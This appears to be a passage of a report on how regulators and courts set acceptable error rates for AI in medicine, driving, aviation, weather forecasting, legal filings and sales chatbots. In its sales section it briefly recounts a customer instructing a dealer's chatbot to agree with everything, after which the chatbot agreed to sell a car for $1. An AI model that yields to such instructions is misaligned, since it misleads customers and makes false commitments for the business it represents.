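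The FDA has said more about generative AI, which can give a different answer each time to the same question. In an August discussion paper, the agency (FDA, 2026) suggested something like a medical board exam, followed by supervised use on real cases. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a device might have to match "a median clinician in practice". Half of all clinicians are better than the median. A device exactly as good as the median clinician would also score below that clinician in about half of all tests, so the FDA would need to allow a margin like the Swedish trial's 20%.

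The paper would also scale the evidence to both how far a device acts on its own and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Covington, a law firm with medical device clients, notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two-part approach but warns that badly set rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

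Of the five explanations, the interest-group view fits medicine best. It predicted easy approval for AI that assists doctors and obstacles for AI that replaces them. Tools for radiologists make up more than three-quarters of the authorised devices, while AI that prescribes has a pilot in one state and faces organised opposition. The eye test is only a partial exception, because it brings specialists work by referring patients to them.

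The cost view did nearly as well. It predicted a threshold close to doctors' own record, which the FDA has suggested and the Swedish trial used. It also predicted that the threshold would rise as systems improve, but it is too early to tell.

The results for irreversibility are mixed. The FDA's proposal considers how much harm an error could cause, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some medical AI, so software that drafts a doctor's notes can go unreviewed. But all 691 devices in the earlier study had the same risk class, whether an error would cause a short delay or a missed stroke.

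The other two views have had no real test. The FDA published its paper after two advisory meetings, with no famous death beforehand, but the paper isn't a rule. The blame view's prediction depends on whom the law holds responsible, and Axios reports that who pays for an AI's mistake is still largely unsettled.

### Cars

Self-driving cars are the best evidence on whether society rewards a low error rate, because one operator now has a long record. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes its crashes and mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

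| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about three. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but differences in how crashes are counted might explain part of a smaller one. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate for injuries to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo didn't adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

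The comparison has other limits. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, but exclude motorways. The cities have little snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's own researchers also did much of the work. A comparison of insurance claims, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), is a useful check, although Waymo collaborated on it too. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

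Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. At the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would bring between three and four deaths. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. If there had been two deaths in all, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the national rate. Serious injuries are more common, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner.

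Other companies' safety is harder to judge. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. Federal regulators require crash reports but have set no maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and each state decides whether to let the cars operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a legal threshold in words rather than as a number. It requires ministers to adopt safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

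A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one. If drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause half the serious crashes, the other drivers have 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average serious crash rate. A self-driving car would then need 44% fewer serious crashes than average to match them. Waymo's cars would easily meet this standard, but a car 10% safer than average would not.

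The phrase can also apply to a single manoeuvre, as it does in English law on careless driving. A car with an excellent record could then fall below the standard by doing something no careful driver would do. Waymo's cars have done this in the US by driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but most of the incidents reported to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026, the agency began investigating whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

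Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, and its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Regulators still treated the fault as a defect. This makes sense because every car shares the software, a driver can be prosecuted for the same mistake, and a low average error rate does not excuse an error that the company could remove.

A 2023 crash involving Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors, shows how quickly a company can lose its permission to operate. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

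Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. It also said Cruise had not at first disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The company then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

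One crash is little evidence of a company's error rate. Human drivers on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses have a serious-injury crash about once every 2.6 million miles, and nobody bans human drivers as a group. The state based its action on how the car behaved after the impact and on whether regulators could trust the company's account.

The reasoning behind the predictions for the five professions extends to driving. The blame and visibility views fit the Cruise case about equally well, because the car's cameras had recorded everything, one company was answerable, and the story was national news. The penalties for false and incomplete reports favour the blame view, since they punished the company for making the error harder to trace. Britain's Act also fits that view, because it makes the company behind an authorised car responsible for how the car drives itself, and makes it a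 crime to withhold safety information. The crash and school bus cases have not led to a national limit on crash rates in the US, which counts against the visibility view.

The interest-group view fits the evidence less well. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American lorry drivers, backed two California bills to require a trained human in heavy self-driving lorries. The legislature passed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Defenders of the view could answer that technology companies were the stronger lobby, but they would need to have said so beforehand. The cost view fits the British threshold, which is about what a good driver achieves, and the school bus inquiry, since a software fix is cheap. Irreversibility explains little here, because regulators acted against Waymo when nobody had been hurt.

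### Aircraft

Aviation has the strictest threshold and the least AI in use. A machine-learning system whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet the same limit as any other such system, but developers can't provide the usual evidence for software. The DO-178 software standard expects them to trace each part of the code to a written requirement. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network fulfils, because the network learns its behaviour from data.

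Researchers have mathematically proved safety properties of small neural networks. Levy and Perl describe the best-known case, a set of 300-neuron networks that tell a drone how to avoid a collision. The proofs take too much computing to be practical beyond a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern image-recognition system has.

Aviation regulators have started with uses in which a human can catch the errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and left more autonomous AI for later. It proposed formal specifications in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety also calls for introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, which are harder to approve because they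 change after they are tested.

A conventional safety monitor could make the limit achievable. Suppose a neural network that guides landings makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a simple program checks its output and hands control to a standard system if the output looks wrong. If the program misses one error in 100,000, the combined system fails dangerously once in a billion hours (1/10,000 × 1/100,000). By the rule of three, confirming the network's own rate takes only 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error. As with second readings of scans, this works only if the two don't fail on the same cases, so the monitor should use different sensors and a different method.

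Flying with fewer pilots raises the same question about a person. Aviation doctors in Europe have long allowed a pilot flying with another to have up to a 1% chance a year of sudden incapacity, and their reasoning leads back to the billion:

- *Chance per hour.* A year has 8,760 hours, so 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
- *Critical time.* Incapacity is most dangerous during take-off and landing, about a tenth of the flight, which leaves one in 10 million.
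- *Rescue by the second pilot.* In simulators, the other pilot failed to recover about once in 100 times, which leaves one in a billion.

Without a second pilot, the last step disappears, so the risk is 100 times the limit. Automation could replace that pilot in an emergency if it took over successfully at least 99 times in 100. Simulating 300 emergencies without a failure would show this. But a second pilot also catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work and keeps the first one alert.

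Manufacturers have therefore proposed a smaller change, in which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. Airlines could then use two pilots on long flights that now need three or four. EASA commissioned a study of the idea, and in 2025 the researchers concluded that they could not show it to be as safe as two pilots at the controls. They were concerned about incapacity, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking. Pilots' unions in Europe and the US had campaigned against the idea for years. US rules still require at least two pilots on every airliner.

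The rules still require a second pilot, as the interest-group view predicted. But nobody has shown that flying with one pilot would be as safe, so the unions may have won because they were right. If a later study found no loss of safety and the rule stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence for the interest-group view.

Private flying separates the explanations better. The irreversibility explanation predicted equally strict rules for private aircraft and airliners, but the rules for private aircraft are looser. A private pilot may fly alone, and in 2020 the FAA approved a Garmin system for small aircraft that lands the plane when a passenger presses a button. The system uses conventional software, but it does the second pilot's most important job in an emergency. The cost explanation predicted the looser rules, because a small aircraft has few people to share the cost of a second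 pilot, and because nobody else aboard may be able to land if the pilot can't.

Aviation is strict about AI, as the blame and visibility views predicted, but it was already strict about everything else. The visibility view also predicted that the rules would tighten after a crash. No airliner has yet crashed because of machine learning, so that prediction is untested.

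## Error thresholds for AI in forecasting, law and sales

Almost nobody needs a regulator's approval to use AI for weather forecasting, legal research or answering customers' questions. Weather services decide for themselves whether a model is good enough. Courts and consumer agencies usually step in only after an AI system has misled someone.

### Weather models in routine use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe, began using an AI model routinely in February 2025. That July it added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the outlook is (ECMWF, 2025). The US weather service followed in December 2025 and Germany's in March 2026. All three still run their older models, which calculate the weather from the equations of physics. AI models instead learn from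 decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next.

AI weather models are usually more accurate than physics-based ones and much cheaper to run. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI system's errors are 5% to 15% lower than its physics model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. Forecasts from the American AI ensemble stay useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those from the physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The AI models are also improving quickly. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's latest model beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10% on upper-air conditions in the first week of the forecast. However, Google ran the comparison itself, and it covered only six weeks of one summer.

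Whether AI or physics models forecast weather better depends on what researchers measure. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based ensemble did substantially better, but the gap shrank greatly after they corrected both for systematic errors. They also note that the AI ensemble runs ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

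AI's clearest success is in forecasting hurricane tracks. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the US National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the model was also ahead of the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific up to early September 2026.

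AI models tend to underestimate the strength of hurricanes, partly because of how developers train them. Many models learn to minimise the average squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 km/h to one and leaving 20 km/h in the other. A forecast of 60 for both towns is always wrong by 40, for a squared error of 1,600. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 80 the other half, for an average squared error of 3,200. The blurred forecast has half the error, but it doesn't warn either town of possible 100 km/h winds. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous storms a model will miss.

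### What weather services had to show

The German service describes its adoption process in the most detail. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service first checked the AI model against a year of observations. The AI model was better than the physics model for most surface variables in the first few days but worse for air pressure after about two days. Forecasters then compared the two models almost daily for six months and judged them very similar for Germany, though the AI model tended to under-predict strong winds. The forecasters used no numerical measures in this assessment, so the model had no particular score to reach.

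NOAA, the US weather agency, adopted an AI model that it knew was worse in one important respect, forecasting hurricane strength. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* lists this among the first version's results, alongside better forecasts of hurricane tracks. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced an upgrade to fix the problem, which took effect the same day. In June 2026, six months after it began using the models, the agency opened public pages showing their accuracy.

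None of the three services needed approval from an outside regulator or had to meet a legal limit on errors. ECMWF presents its results each year to an advisory committee of its member states, which is the closest thing to outside review. Forecasting isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

India came closer to setting a threshold in 2025, when it chose AI models to tell farmers when the monsoon would arrive. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), one model failed because its miss rate and average error were not both low enough. Others failed because they couldn't run quickly on current data or weren't skilful several weeks ahead. The forecasts went to 38 million farmers. If a false start to the rains led one in 100 of them to lose $20 of seed, the total loss would be $7.6 million.

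The cost explanation predicted that AI forecasts would be approved once they matched existing forecasts at lower cost, which is roughly what happened. The interest-group view also fits the outcome, since it predicted few obstacles where the profession has little power.

The blame explanation fits these cases poorly. It implies more caution about definite forecasts than about probabilities, but ECMWF adopted its single AI forecast about four months before the ensemble. The German service also gave up exact reproducibility, the ability to rerun a forecast and get an identical result, because the computing required outweighed the benefit. An agency worried about tracing errors would have been more reluctant to give this up.

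The irreversibility view predicted strict rules for AI that can withhold a warning and lenient ones for AI that can only give forecasters more information. So far, AI has only advised forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett answers with a "resounding" no when asked whether AI will replace human hurricane forecasters. The visibility view predicted new limits after a missed disaster, but no disaster has yet been blamed mainly on an AI forecast.

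### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have been much stricter about one kind of AI error, citing cases that don't exist. The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In June 2023, a New York federal judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions. It listed 2,184 worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the US, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives a total of over 2,293, probably from a later date. Vaquill attributes 885 of the US entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The US entries for lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 up to October.

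Most of these lawyers escaped serious punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five, and a payment in 158, with a median of $3,000. Some penalties are much heavier, and courts have often tied them to how honest the lawyer was after someone noticed the problem.

| Case | Penalty | Conduct the court considered |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204 in fines and fees | Lawyers deleted the fake cases without correcting the argument, which the judge called a cover-up |
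| *Fletcher v. Experian* (federal appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming, and the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (federal appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Lawyers did not disclose their use of AI when they corrected the filing |
| Arleesha Wilson (Ohio, November 2026) | Indefinite suspension | Dishonesty about four invented cases, and other misconduct |

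The Oregon judge called *Couvrette* a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reports. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case in which a firm avoided sanctions by being open with the court. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) lists neglect of clients among Wilson's other violations, so her suspension does not show how four fake citations alone would be punished.

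None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written text or how many fake citations go unnoticed. Williams cites a study in which detection software flagged about 1% of sampled federal complaints as AI-written in 2023 and 18% in 2026, so much of the rise in sanctions may come from wider use of AI. Some may also come from judges and opponents checking citations more carefully.

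The Oregon Court of Appeals charges $500 for an invented citation and $1,000 for an invented quotation, according to Shadow AI Watch. By Hand's formula, this is too little to make checking worthwhile. Suppose checking a citation takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $240 an hour, or $40, and an AI tool invents one citation in 50. Skipping the check then costs only $10 in expected fines, even if the court catches every fake. The fines alone would justify checking only if the tool invented more than 8% of its citations. The rest of the incentive has to come from the risk of losing the case, paying the other side's fees or being suspended.

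### Error rates and rules for lawyers

The available tests of legal AI are out of date. Williams cites one in which general-purpose chatbots gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. Both tests used systems from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. In a more recent comparison, law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to other professors' answers, though the study did not check which answers were correct.

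Software that looks for fake citations is also unreliable. In a 2026 benchmark by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson, the most sensitive system found 83% of the errors the researchers planted in legal briefs. But more than half of the citations it flagged were correct, so a lawyer would have many false alarms to check.

The rules don't set an acceptable error rate either. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI requires lawyers to understand a tool's limits and to check its output as much as the task and tool require. New York's court system adopted a policy, effective in June 2026, that permits AI and offers judges a model rule under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have reviewed it and made sure it contains no invented cases. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that such rules replace evidence with procedure. Lawyers must judge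 how much checking a tool needs, but nobody has measured how often it fails at their particular task.

Careful review also can't catch every type of error. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But if the AI leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can only find it by redoing the research.

Courts accept some errors when the error rate is easy to measure. For more than a decade, they have let lawyers use software to find relevant documents in large collections. If experts read a sample containing 100 relevant documents and the software found 80 of them, its recall is 80%, and the two sides can argue over whether that is enough. No such sample exists for a brief, and a court is unlikely to forgive one invented case because the other 49 citations are real.

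### Traceable errors or a protected market

The sanctions for invented citations don't look like an attempt by lawyers to keep AI out of their business, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. Many punish lawyers, including some who used AI products designed for the profession. The sanctions also apply older duties that bind anyone who signs a court filing, so a lawyer who made up a case without AI would have broken the same rules. The simpler explanation is that courts punish invented cases because they are among the easiest legal errors to prove, as the blame view predicted. That view also predicted leniency for poor strategy, and a missed precedent rarely brings a penalty.

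Lawyers protect their market through laws on who may give legal advice. Most American states make it an offence to practise law without a licence. In early 2023, DoNotPay planned to have AI tell a defendant, through an earpiece, what to say in traffic court. Its founder dropped the plan, saying state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. These laws also restrict human advisers. In 2025, a federal appeals court set aside an injunction that had let a New York non-profit train volunteers without law degrees to advise people sued over debts.

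The prediction from the interest-group view, that lawyers could use AI that the public could not, holds for selling legal advice but not for handling one's own case. Anyone can ask a chatbot a legal question and file what it writes in court, as hundreds of people in Charlotin's database have done. But a company that sells a chatbot's answers as legal advice risks prosecution, while a law firm can use the same chatbot to draft advice and charge for it.

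On the cost view, rules should be looser where the alternative is no lawyer. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Yet New York's rule holds people without lawyers to the same duty to check as professionals. Some judges are more lenient. In one case in Charlotin's database, a court in Washington, DC, warned a plaintiff without a lawyer about four invented cases but imposed no sanction for them, though it dismissed the complaint.

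American courts have not applied the strictest rules to AI used in sentencing, although such rules would be expected there because the harm from errors is irreversible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score, whose maker kept its method secret, as long as they received written warnings about the score's limits. The court set no minimum accuracy. The EU's rules are closer to what would be expected, because its AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret the law as high-risk but does not classify lawyers' own research tools that way.

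The new rules followed *Mata*, a dispute over a passenger's knee injury in which the fake case citations were embarrassing but not frightening. Under the visibility view, we would have expected the rules to follow a notorious wrongful conviction.

### Who answers for a sales chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its site explained, and it refused to refund him. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal hearing the case took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

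The tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but legislators have since taken the same position. Under Utah's 2024 law on AI, a company accused of breaking consumer law cannot defend itself by blaming the AI for a false statement. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

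The reasonable care test depends on the company's conduct and the customer's reliance, so it doesn't limit how often a chatbot may be wrong. A customer who knows an offer is absurd would probably lose in court. In 2023, a customer of a California Chevrolet dealer told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, and it agreed to sell him a new car for $1. The dealer didn't honour the offer, and no court ruled on whether it had to.

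The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires companies to have evidence for the claims they advertise, including claims about accuracy. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which advertised that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. Another company, DoNotPay, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC accused it of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

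A company that advertises 98% accuracy must be able to support that number. Companies that advertise no number don't face this requirement, so although it protects buyers from false claims, it also gives sellers a reason to keep quiet about how often their products are wrong.

Disclosure rules for chatbots don't set a standard for how accurate they must be. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people about whether they are dealing with a human in order to sell them something. Maine passed a similar law in 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

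### Small losses and millions of customers

Suing over each mistake works badly when the same mistake affects many people. This is less of a problem with human sales staff, who also make mistakes but rarely all make the same one. Suppose a retailer's chatbot misstates the refund policy to 100,000 customers in a year, costing them $60 each, or $6 million in total. If only one customer in 1,000 brings a claim, the retailer pays $6,000 and keeps the rest. It would have to pay each successful claimant $60,000 to bear the full cost of the error.

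Customers could sue as a group, and a chatbot's stored conversations would make it easy to find everyone who got the wrong answer. But US companies can often block group lawsuits with a contract clause that requires individual arbitration. In 2017 the federal consumer finance regulator banned such clauses for banks and lenders, and Congress repealed the ban within months, after the industry lobbied against it.

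This supports the interest-group prediction that sellers would defeat duties to disclose or check AI, though they failed to stop the disclosure laws. In December 2025, the FTC also withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The other predictions for sales mostly held. The rules are light where firms can give refunds and most losses are small. The irreversibility and cost explanations both predicted this, so evidence from sales can't distinguish between them. The blame view predicted strictness about specific promises and leniency about poor advice. Air Canada's chatbot had stated a specific rule and Workado had advertised a specific number, while no comparable ruling has penalised a company because its chatbot recommended a disappointing product. The visibility view predicted leniency until a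 national scandal, and no sales chatbot has yet caused one on the scale of PPI.
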